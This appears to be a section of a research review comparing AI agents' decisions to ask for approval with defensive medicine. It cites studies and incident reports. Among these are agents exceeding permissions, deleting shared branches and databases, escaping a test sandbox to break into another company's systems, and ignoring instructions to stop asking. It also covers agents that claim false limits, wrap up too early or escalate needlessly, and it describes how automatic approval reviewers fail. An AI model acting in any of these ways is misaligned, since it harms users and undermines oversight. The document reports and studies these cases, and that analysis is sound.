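*Act or Escalate?* estimates the escalation threshold of eight models, meaning how sure each must be before it acts without asking. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either acted on its prediction or escalated to a human. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure and recorded how often each model escalated. They then fitted a straight line to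 the results and defined a model's threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

The prompts in this part of the study gave no information about how bad an error or an escalation would be. But if a model treated the stated accuracy as correct and weighed the two outcomes sensibly, its threshold would show how much worse it rated an error than an escalation. The table shows the results of applying the threshold formula to the measured thresholds.

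| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error, if escalating costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none fits |

Neither model size nor family explains these differences. GPT-5-nano was much more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini, but the larger of the two Qwen models was more cautious than the smaller one.

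A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Blame-shifting can't easily explain this, because an agent that could not be mistaken would gain nothing by asking, even if approval cleared it of all blame for mistakes. A habit of escalating, or training that rewarded escalation for its own sake, would explain it better. The models may also have doubted that the stated accuracy applied to their case. The fitted line also simplifies the data, since some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy increased.

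The models' escalation thresholds were largely unrelated to their confidence in their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that confidence by removing the accuracy figure from the prompt and seeing how often each model escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had when the stated accuracy was 80%, they inferred that it believed itself to be right 80% of the time. The inferred beliefs ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Of the two models with thresholds over 100%, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest confidence of all eight and Mixtral 8x7B had the highest.

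The subject of the decision could matter more than the model's chance of being right. In a fifth set of cases, the models predicted whom a person would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable accident. With the accuracy figure in the prompt, they escalated between 68% and 98% of the time, and removing the figure changed little for most models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju attribute this to the models recognising that such dilemmas are uncertain. The models may also have treated life-and-death choices as ones that humans should make, in which case they were right to escalate however accurate their predictions were.

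Two of the models got better at deciding when to escalate once they were told the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so they should have escalated whenever the stated accuracy was below 75%. The next table shows how often each model chose correctly.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
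| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Costs not stated, more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated, more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs hardly helped until it could also reason at length. The researchers then trained it on worked examples that used the accuracy figure from the prompt to calculate the expected cost of acting. After that, it chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which the training had not covered.

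That result depended on the prompt supplying the model's accuracy, which is the hardest part of the calculation. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but when the penalty for an error was four times that for escalating, it made the right choice only 48–68% of the time. A real agent seldom gets a reliable estimate of its own accuracy, so training it to weigh errors against escalation would solve only part of the problem.

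A model's doubts affect what it does, even when they have little to do with its abilities. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let models reason about a factual question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of that reasoning. The model could then answer or call a tool for help. Across nine small and medium-sized models, the doubtful sentence raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the confident one. For larger models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

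These extra requests for help were poorly timed. When an added sentence changed a model's decision, the new decision suited the model's actual ability in a median of 42% of cases, only 2 percentage points better than changing decisions at random. The models were calling on a tool, not a person, so shifting blame probably played no part. Training a model to express doubt more often may lead it to ask for help more often, but not at better moments.

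*Act or Escalate?* tested models of the GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 generation, so their thresholds may not apply to current agents. Some newer models may be more willing to ask. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested whether models promise things they can't deliver, such as a reminder when they have no means of sending one. GPT-6.1 Sol made such promises much less often than small open models. When it had a scheduling tool, it used the tool to back up its promise in 34.8% of its responses. Another 36.5% fell into a residual category, and in most of those it asked something before acting. These questions may well have been useful, because people do not always say when they want a reminder.

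### When a superior offers to take responsibility

If agents escalate to avoid blame, they should escalate less when someone else agrees to take the blame. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) includes such an offer in a test of how models handle company rules. The model plays an employee who can follow a rule, break it for the good of the business, or escalate to a superior. In one case, the rule forbids custom features, but a large customer will leave unless the company builds one for it. Each case has a plain version and five versions that add different reasons to break the rule, such as a threat from the customer or a bonus for the employee.

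GPT-5 escalated in 31.3% of the plain cases, but in 54% to 72% of cases with pressure to break the rule, depending on the kind of pressure. In one version, someone senior offers to take the blame. In the customer example, an executive privately authorises an exception and promises to "take full responsibility". GPT-5 evidently still escalated more often with this offer than in the plain cases.

This is weak evidence that GPT-5 wasn't trying to avoid blame, because the offer is not the only difference between the two versions. The executive also tells the employee not to lose the customer, and a senior colleague says that the rule is just a formality. The plain version contains neither. To isolate the offer's effect, one would have to compare the version with the offer to an otherwise identical one in which the executive says nothing about responsibility.

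A private promise might not reassure a blame-averse employee anyway, because the executive could deny it later, so the employee might escalate to get the decision on record. GPT-4.1 gave a somewhat similar reason for escalating in a hiring case, citing future accountability, fairness to the other candidates and the need for a formal decision from the organisation. Gemma 3 broke the rule under the same kind of pressure, and its explanation was that the matter must already have reached senior management. These explanations are consistent with what the models did, but a model's account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

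Escalating was often a sensible choice in these cases, because an employee who stands to gain from a decision has a good reason to let someone else make it. When breaking the rule would earn the employee a bonus or a promotion, the human participants broke it 20.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% in the plain version. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss did so in no more than 4% of cases. The participants often disagreed with one another, so there was no agreed right answer to measure the models against.

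The models also differed widely before any pressure was applied. GPT-4.1-mini escalated 79.8% of the plain cases, while Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the rule in roughly 70% of them. All these models are now out of date. Kawarada and colleagues wrote the cases in Japanese, and models might respond differently in other languages.

### When the model will be held responsible

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite approach by warning two models that they would be held responsible for work they delegated to another AI. The warning made one model much more cautious but backfired with the other.

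The result shows that a warning about responsibility can change a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that agents ask questions to shift blame, because those models were handling harmful requests and had no user to consult. Unless training had included similar warnings, the change in behaviour fits a model that reasons about blame, or imitates people who do, better than one that has only learned which actions need approval. But the two models reacted in opposite ways, so researchers would need to test several models before drawing a general conclusion about questions to users.

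Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that escalated most in *Act or Escalate?*, also played the foraging game studied by Okada and colleagues. Once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices, the model's bias in sharing out credit and blame had no detectable link with how much weight it gave its partner's outcome. Among people, who had taken the greater risk affected how they shared blame for a failure more than how they shared credit for a success, while the opposite was true of the model. The two studies used very different tasks, and the game gave the model no way to ask for help. Still, the model escalated often in one study and showed little sign of acting on blame in the other, which makes habit a more likely explanation for its escalations than self-protection.

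## Records of deployed agents: how often they ask and how people answer

Coding agents in everyday use usually continue without asking, and people approve nearly every command that needs their approval. These findings come from logs of real sessions, which cover far more work than the controlled tests. But the logs weren't collected to study blame, and they don't show who would have been held responsible for a mistake.

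### How often Claude Code asks

The largest study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), draws on millions of interactions with Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude sort the conversations into categories instead of reading them themselves. They counted in *turns*, each of which starts when the user sends a message and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts.

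In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but Anthropic calls the increase slight. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The pattern fits informative questions, because a complex request usually leaves more unsaid, but it would also fit defensive ones, because a complex task offers more ways to fail. Telling them apart would require comparing users who could help with users who had nothing to add, which the study doesn't do.

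*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an outside dataset, contains almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. In these sessions, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. Users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that it had failed about 46% of the time.

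Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers counted. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted only the questions that Claude asked through a tool that shows the user possible answers. Across the whole dataset, agents used that tool 8,601 times in response to about 229,000 prompts, or once every 27 prompts, which is close to the 3% figure. An agent that ended an ordinary message with "Shall I proceed?" would not have used the tool, so the 3% is probably too low and may leave out the emptiest questions. These programmers may also be unusual, since they had all adopted a new logging tool and about 16% of the sessions came from the code repository of the company that makes it.

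### Why Claude stops

Anthropic also had Claude classify its reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns. The table lists the five most common. The example questions are invented, and most come from the database migration.

| Reason for stopping | Share | A question worth asking | A question the agent could have skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | "Do you want to pay for a bigger disk or delete the backups?" | "Should I copy the largest tables first or last?" |
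| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | "What error do you see on your phone?" | "Does a nightly job still read this folder?" |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | "Which of the two customer databases do you mean?" | "Do you want all the tables moved?" |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | "Can you give me access to the new server?" | "What is the password?", when the user has already given it |
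| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | "This deletes your only copy of the 2023 orders. Should I go ahead?" | "Shall I proceed?" |

Anthropic categorized questions by what they were about, not by whether the answer mattered. Defensive questions make up at most about a tenth of Claude's stops if they are mostly bare requests for approval, but there could be many more if they also ask the user to choose between options.

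Some choices depend on the user's preferences, and an agent shouldn't guess them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who asked whether a website could split its list of memes into pages. The agent instead built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled, and the programmer had to ask how to get to the next page. Offering a choice between the two designs would have avoided the confusion. The study covers 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from SWE-chat. In about 1,900 episodes, an agent filled an important gap in its instructions with a guess that missed what the programmer wanted.

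Other choices are judgements that the agent could have made itself. Suppose the migration agent offers the engineer two tools for copying the data and recommends the faster one. The engineer knows neither tool and picks the recommended one, so offering the choice is much like asking "Shall I proceed?" It might shift even more responsibility to the engineer, since people who had two options in the drone experiment felt more responsible for the crash than people who had only one.

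We can't tell from logs which kind of choice is more common, because logs don't show what the agent would have done without an answer. If the engineer replies "Delete the backups", the agent might have deleted them anyway, or it might have bought a bigger disk. Logs also miss many of the questions that an agent should have asked. Tang, Chen and colleagues counted a failure only if the programmer visibly objected or corrected the agent, so their count excludes wrong guesses that nobody noticed. Interruptions give some evidence of these missing questions. In Anthropic's study, users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and Claude could presumably have asked for some of that context.

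### Two signs of empty asking

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) gives an anecdote from one well-documented project in which an agent's questions did little to advance the work. A person worked with Claude Code to speed up kernels, the low-level routines that do a program's heavy computing. The agent asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which offered the option of accepting the current state or stopping. It also claimed 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible.

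The large improvements all came after the person questioned such a limit or asked about a different part of the system. None came after the person supplied a fact the agent lacked, and the agent could already make every measurement it needed. If the person had accepted one of the offers to stop, leaving the work unfinished would have become the person's decision. That would have shifted responsibility, but a simpler explanation for the offers is that the agent tended to wrap up too early. Some of these questions may also have been reasonable, because the person should decide whether more speed is worth more time and money.

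The other sign comes from programmers who told their agents to stop asking for confirmation. Tang, Chen and colleagues found that some agents kept asking even after repeated complaints, though they didn't report a separate count of these cases. A programmer who says "don't ask" has more or less accepted responsibility in advance, so an agent that was reasoning about blame should have had less reason to ask. Asking anyway looks more like a habit, or like a failure to follow instructions, which was the most common cause of trouble in the study.

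### What approval prompts achieve

Until August 2026, Claude Code's harness made users approve each command and file change by default. Claude didn't choose to request these approvals, but users' answers show how much thought people give to them.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed this to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve about 99% of them.

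Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is only slightly higher than the 3% of all prompts that real users reject.

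The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose database is at risk, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Something besides fatigue could also explain the decline over a session, because testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the results, which support its decision to replace most of the prompts with an automatic check, called auto mode, that blocked 89% of the same commands.

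If the 5% figure holds for real work, people prompted late in a long session will stop one dangerous command in 20 and be on record as approving the other 19. A defensive question has the same effect, although here no model chose to ask.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says of auto mode, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time", but Kai goes back to reviewing items individually when the work affects other teams. This is an anecdote that Anthropic chose to promote the feature, but it shows a user who minds being asked about everything and still wants a say in some things.

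An automatic reviewer can also treat an approval as covering more than the user meant. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" wants the agent to tidy a proposed change to the code, but hasn't allowed it to overwrite the record of earlier changes.

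An AI grader that made the same error would give agents a reason to collect vague approvals. But Anthropic built this reviewer to block actions, so the result doesn't show how graders score Claude in training.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user directly. Records from after the change should therefore contain fewer forced prompts, and a larger share of the questions should be ones Claude chose to ask.

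### Approving a plan instead of each step

Anthropic had already responded to approval fatigue with Plan Mode, in which Claude sets out everything it intends to do and the user can edit, approve or reject the plan before work starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts.

SWE-chat shows a similar pattern. When Claude finishes a plan, it calls a tool that marks the move from planning to acting. That tool accounts for only 0.1% of tool calls in the dataset, but it was the last tool called before 14.7% of user interruptions. Programmers apparently read plans and often want to change them.

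A higher rejection rate doesn't prove that users judge plans well. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and some users may reject one just to adjust a detail. Still, asking for approval can only improve outcomes if people sometimes say no, and they seem much more willing to reject a plan than a single command.

An approved plan may not cover what the agent discovers later. In the database migration, the agent finds the old backups partway through, so the plan the engineer approved at the start could not have mentioned them. If the agent treated that approval as covering the deletion, it would make the same mistake as Anthropic's automatic reviewer. It needs to go back to the engineer with the new facts.

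Experienced users rely less on approving actions in advance. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Watching works for mistakes that take a while to do harm, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

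### When agents go ahead without permission

The best argument for accepting some needless questions is that an unauthorised action can do much more damage than an interruption. That is why the agent in the database example had to be 98% sure before acting alone.

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which agents went beyond what its own staff intended. In one, someone asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project), and it deleted branches on the shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager agents that were trying to help but took initiative the user hadn't intended.

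An informative question would have helped in both cases. The first agent could have asked, "Only the branches on your computer, or the shared ones too?" A user thinking only of their own computer would probably have said yes to "Shall I proceed?" So these incidents are evidence for asking about the right things, but only weak evidence for bare requests for approval.

Serious harm seems to be rare, at least in published logs. In about 90% of the 16,118 episodes that Tang, Chen and colleagues identified, the programmer lost only effort or trust, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. About 10% of all episodes involved an agent doing more than the programmer had asked. Some agents treated a question as an instruction. When one user asked why a slide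 was in landscape format, the agent changed the format of the slides, although the user wanted them all in landscape.

These figures probably understate the danger of letting agents work unsupervised, because the programmers were there to catch mistakes. In 91% of the cases where the logs showed a problem being solved, the programmer's objection prompted the agent to fix it. The same study found agents that kept asking for confirmation after being told not to, and agents that skipped confirmation when it was required. Telling agents to ask more often, or less often, would fix one of these failures and could worsen the other.

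OpenAI faced a similar trade-off in September 2026, when it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before release. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. But the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete.

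Training the model to stop less often may also have taught it to ask for permission less often, but OpenAI has not established this. It planned to investigate the cause.

Better questions can't prevent every kind of overreach. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that agents must ask first would have helped only if those agents had obeyed it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later. OpenAI responded by pausing the training of new models for two weeks, monitoring more closely and further isolating its test environments.

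If approval fatigue works as Anthropic's experiment suggests, each needless question also makes users a little less likely to notice a dangerous request. An agent can limit this effect by asking for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, so this would mean about one question per 125 actions. The agent would have to recognise those actions, though, which Claude Code apparently failed to do before it deleted Grigorev's course platform.

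## Medicine: surveys and natural experiments on self-protective care

Most doctors say that they sometimes order a test or refer a patient to protect themselves from a lawsuit. But when the law makes suing them harder, the amount of care they give falls by a few per cent or not at all. So even people who can describe their own motives seem to misjudge how much the fear of blame affects them. Doctors also ask the families of dying patients a question similar to an AI agent's "Shall I proceed?", and there is a proposal for replacing it.

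### Extra care and avoided patients

*Defensive medicine* is care that departs from sound practice mainly because the doctor fears a lawsuit. The idea emerged in the United States in the 1970s, when negligence claims were growing. According to the MPS Foundation, a medical research funder, at least 1,000 journal articles have dealt with the subject, but researchers still disagree about how common defensive medicine is and even whether it exists.

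Self-protective care takes two forms. In *assurance behaviour*, a doctor orders care the patient doesn't need, such as a scan or a specialist's opinion. In *avoidance behaviour*, a doctor does too little, for example by turning away patients with complicated illnesses or giving up a risky operation. For an AI agent, the equivalent of assurance is a needless question, and the equivalent of avoidance is a refusal, such as declining to work on a database to avoid the risk of losing it. Researchers know more about assurance, because treatment records don't include the patients a doctor turned away.

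Defensive medicine is hard to measure because it is usually defined by the doctor's motive. Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive healthcare practice*, reviewed 17 studies of how clinicians describe it in their own words. One doctor gave the example of a baby who may be ill shortly before birth. Inducing labour would put the baby under stress, while a planned caesarean brings the best staff together at a known time and is also easier to defend in court. Because the medical and legal reasons both favour a caesarean, even the doctor may not know which one decided the choice.

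The definition of a defensive question for agents avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on the question's effect. But anyone who wants to know *why* an agent asks has the same problem as researchers who study doctors.

### What doctors report

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania about defensive medicine and published the results in 2005. The 824 participants worked in emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopaedics, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, or radiology, all of which carry a high risk of lawsuits. Several major insurers had recently left the state, and the price of malpractice insurance had risen sharply.

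Fox News reported that 93% of the doctors surveyed said they practised defensively, and that 92% ordered tests, procedures or referrals for this reason. According to *Collateral Victims of Defensive Medical Practice*, 43% used unnecessary scans, and 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up complication-prone procedures.

These figures say little about how much care is defensive. Chan, in *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common*, explains that the survey asked doctors how often they practised defensively, and a doctor who does so twice a year can truthfully report doing it. A later survey of 211 doctors in Jordan shows how much depends on where researchers draw the line. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* gives the full range of answers about unnecessary consultations with colleagues:

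| How often the doctor requests them | Share of doctors |
|---|---|
| Never | 27.0% |
| Rarely | 44.6% |
| Sometimes | 20.8% |
| Usually | 7.6% |
| Always | 0% |

Among these doctors, 73% request unnecessary consultations, but only 28% do so at least sometimes and 8% usually do, so the reported rate depends on the cutoff. An Egyptian survey found a rate of 95% by counting any doctor who had done something defensive at least once in their career.

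The doctors' reports could also be too high because the questions suggest an explanation. A doctor who orders many scans may do so from habit, from fear of missing an illness, or because patients expect it. If a survey mentions lawsuits, the doctor may attribute the scans to lawsuits. Lorenc and colleagues note that reported rates vary a good deal with the framing of the question. In the interviews they reviewed, most clinicians agreed that defensive practice was widespread, but few could name a specific treatment they had given for that reason, apart from caesareans. Pennsylvania's doctors may also have wanted to draw attention to the price of their insurance. (On the other hand, some doctors may be embarrassed to admit that they order unnecessary care, which would make the figures too low.)

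The surveys do seem to measure something real. Kessler's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* reports that after some American states limited doctors' liability, the reported influence of malpractice pressure declined among doctors in those states, compared with doctors elsewhere. Doctors recently sued by a patient were also more likely to say that they had changed how they practised. But these are self-reports, and actual practice may not have changed to the same extent.

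### Care under different liability rules

Researchers can avoid relying on doctors' accounts by using *natural experiments*, in which a law happens to give some doctors more protection from lawsuits than similar doctors have. If fear of lawsuits causes unnecessary care, the better-protected doctors should provide less of it, and their patients should do no worse.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans who went to hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared trends in states that had directly limited doctors' liability, for instance by capping the damages a patient could win, with trends in states that had not. The direct limits reduced hospital spending by 5 to 9%, while deaths and serious complications hardly changed. Kessler calculated that the extra treatment caused by liability pressure cost more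 than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

The effect was larger for patients with a poor blood supply to the heart than for patients who had suffered a heart attack. This makes sense if defensive care is most common when the need for treatment is unclear. The study's main weakness is that the states were not chosen at random. The study controlled for fixed differences between states and for their legal and political characteristics, but something else that affected spending could have changed at the same time as the law.

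Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, studied a stronger legal protection. Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to sue over emergency care. Proving ordinary carelessness was no longer enough. Under the usual reading of the new standard, a patient had to show that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and carried on with "conscious indifference". Many lawyers and journalists called this virtual immunity.

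The researchers examined 3.87 million emergency visits between 1997 and 2011 by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. They compared the change in each of the three states with the change in nearby states. The table shows the estimated effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| State | Charges per visit | Patients who had a CT or MRI scan, in percentage points | Patients admitted to hospital, in percentage points |
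|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | +1.2% (−1.4 to 3.8) | +0.2 (−1.2 to 1.6) | 0.0 (−0.9 to 0.9) |
| Georgia | −3.6% (−6.2 to −0.9) | +0.6 (−3.3 to 4.5) | −0.2 (−1.2 to 0.9) |
| South Carolina | +1.2% (−2.2 to 4.6) | 0.0 (−0.9 to 1.0) | −0.2 (−4.0 to 1.4) |

Only the charges in Georgia clearly fell, and differences in billing between states could have affected them. The result for scans is the most striking, because emergency doctors mention scans most often when they describe their own defensive practice. In a Massachusetts survey, they estimated that 30% of their CT scans and 19% of their MRI scans were defensive. About 23% of the emergency patients in Texas had a scan. If the Massachusetts estimates applied there and the new law had removed the fear of lawsuits, that share should have fallen by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. The confidence interval rules out a fall of much more than 1 point.

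The doctors may not have believed the law protected them, which is probably the best objection to this study. Waxman and colleagues reply that doctors could have the same doubt about any reform, and that malpractice claims in Texas fell by 60% after 2003. That figure covers all of medicine, not just emergency care, but a fall that large would have been hard for doctors to miss.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a setting in which some patients cannot sue at all. The US military insures its members and their families, and whether a patient can sue depends on who they are and where they receive care:

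| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Serving members of the armed forces | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Their dependants, and retired members | Can sue | Can sue |

Military and civilian hospitals differ in more than whether soldiers can sue, so Frakes and Gruber also measured how care differed between them for patients who could sue in both. They used this difference to remove the effect of the hospital itself. Separately, they studied the closure of several military hospitals, which sent many soldiers to civilian hospitals where they could sue.

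Both methods gave similar results. Hospital patients received about 5% less care, and 22% less diagnostic testing, when they could not sue, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the economists' organisation that first issued the study. The researchers found no sign that these patients did worse, though they don't consider this finding conclusive.

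Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely to be salaried than other doctors, so they may have less reason to order tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. The comparison could also understate the effect, because a military doctor who treats both soldiers and their spouses may order the same tests for both out of habit.

### Why the estimates differ

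Chance alone doesn't explain the differences, because the confidence intervals for Texas and South Carolina rule out a 5% fall in emergency charges, about the size of the fall Frakes and Gruber found in hospital spending. Only Georgia's result is compatible with a fall that large.

One likely reason is that the laws gave different kinds of protection. A soldier in a military hospital can't sue, so the doctor needn't worry about a lawsuit. An emergency doctor in Texas would probably win a lawsuit but may still have to go through it. Later work by Kessler and McClellan suggests that doctors respond to the ordeal of a lawsuit as well as to the damages. They estimated that cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce treatment of elderly heart patients by about 6%, and that settling claims six months sooner would reduce the cost of their hospital treatment by 2.8%.

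The studies also looked at different kinds of care in different periods. Kessler and McClellan's data come from the 1980s, before many American insurers began to restrict what they would pay for. They later found that limits on liability had a smaller effect on patients with milder heart disease in areas where such insurance was common, presumably because insurers had already cut some of the unnecessary care. In an emergency department, a doctor often knows little about the patient and has a scanner nearby, so ordering a scan may be easiest regardless of the law. Waxman and colleagues suggest that doctors kept taking this "path of least resistance" after the reforms.

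Reviews of the wider research have not settled the matter. Lorenc and colleagues cite a review in which about half of the studies found lower health spending after malpractice reforms and the other half found no significant effect. Baicker and Chandra compared American states and found little evidence that liability increased the use of many treatments, although it may have increased screening, such as mammograms.

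Findings are more consistent about where the effect occurs. Frakes and Gruber found it mainly in diagnosis, as did Kessler and McClellan in their later work. Clinicians in the studies Lorenc and colleagues reviewed also mentioned unnecessary tests more often than unnecessary treatments. A test is a relatively easy way for clinicians to show they were careful, even if no result would change the treatment, in which case the test has no value to the patient under the value-of-information formula.

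On balance, the natural experiments suggest that fear of lawsuits has a modest effect on care overall and a larger one on testing. This fits the Pennsylvania survey if nearly all doctors practise defensively now and then, but not the Massachusetts doctors' estimate that almost a third of their CT scans were defensive, unless most of the scans they counted as defensive were due to something other than the law.

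### Handing the patient on

A referral is more like an agent's escalation than a scan is, because it passes the decision to someone else. In a British study that Lorenc and colleagues reviewed, a family doctor admitted to thinking about the courts when referring some women to a breast clinic. Reassuring a woman who turned out to have cancer six months later was "not going to look good in court", the doctor said. Junior doctors also reported bringing in senior colleagues to reduce their own risk.

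Doctors often report defensive referrals in surveys. In the Egyptian survey, these were the most common kind of unnecessary care, and 82.9% of doctors said they had arranged at least one. Insurance Journal's *Tougher State Malpractice Laws May Not Reduce Defensive Medicine* (2014) mentions a 2013 study of patients' records in which doctors who worried more about malpractice sent more of their Medicare patients to emergency departments. But worried doctors may be more cautious in general, so the study doesn't show that fear of lawsuits caused the referrals.

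The natural experiments described here did not measure referrals. The closest measure is hospital admission, which passes an emergency patient to another team. The reforms in Texas, Georgia and South Carolina had no clear effect on admissions. This is evidence against the idea that doctors hand patients on mainly to avoid lawsuits, but it is weak because admission also gives the patient a bed, more tests and constant care.

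A specialist usually knows more than the doctor who makes the referral, so a referral made out of fear can still benefit the patient. But the engineer in the database example knows less about the folder than the agent does. Records and consent forms are therefore a better comparison with "Shall I proceed?" than referrals are.

Clinicians in the studies Lorenc and colleagues reviewed mentioned extra paperwork more often than any other change. A midwife in New Zealand said, "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself." In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, emergency doctors in Turkey said they put more emphasis on informed consent to protect themselves. A Swiss clinician complained that consent forms dehumanised relations with trusting patients. But a few clinicians said worrying about complaints had led them to explain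 more to their patients.

The same legal pressure can lead a doctor to get a hurried signature or to have a better conversation with the patient, perhaps depending on what the doctor expects a court to examine. If a signature is enough, the doctor has little reason to explain anything. Graders who look only for a "yes" in the log could likewise give agents little reason to explain what they are asking.

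### Lawsuits and training penalties

Kessler's explanation of defensive medicine resembles the earlier theory of defensive questions. Health insurance pays for most tests, so neither doctor nor patient bears much of the cost of an unnecessary one. Kessler thinks defensive medicine would probably not be an important social problem if doctors and patients were not shielded from these costs. An agent may similarly bear only a small share of the burden of an interruption.

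That remedy didn't work in the database example, where the agent still gained by asking the new engineer even when it bore the full burden of the question. This is probably because an interruption is a very small burden compared with losing a company's records, while a needless hospital stay is a large one.

Doctors and agents also face very different penalties. Malpractice lawsuits are slow and poorly targeted. Kessler reports that an American malpractice claim took about four years to resolve, that only 1 in 15 patients injured through negligence received compensation, and that five-sixths of the claims that did lead to compensation showed no evidence of negligence. An agent faces penalties only in training, but there it can receive a score after each of many thousands of attempts. Even a slightly smaller penalty for approved mistakes might therefore shape an agent's habits more reliably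 than the law shapes a doctor's. The 5% effect on hospital care can't be used to estimate how many of an agent's questions are defensive.

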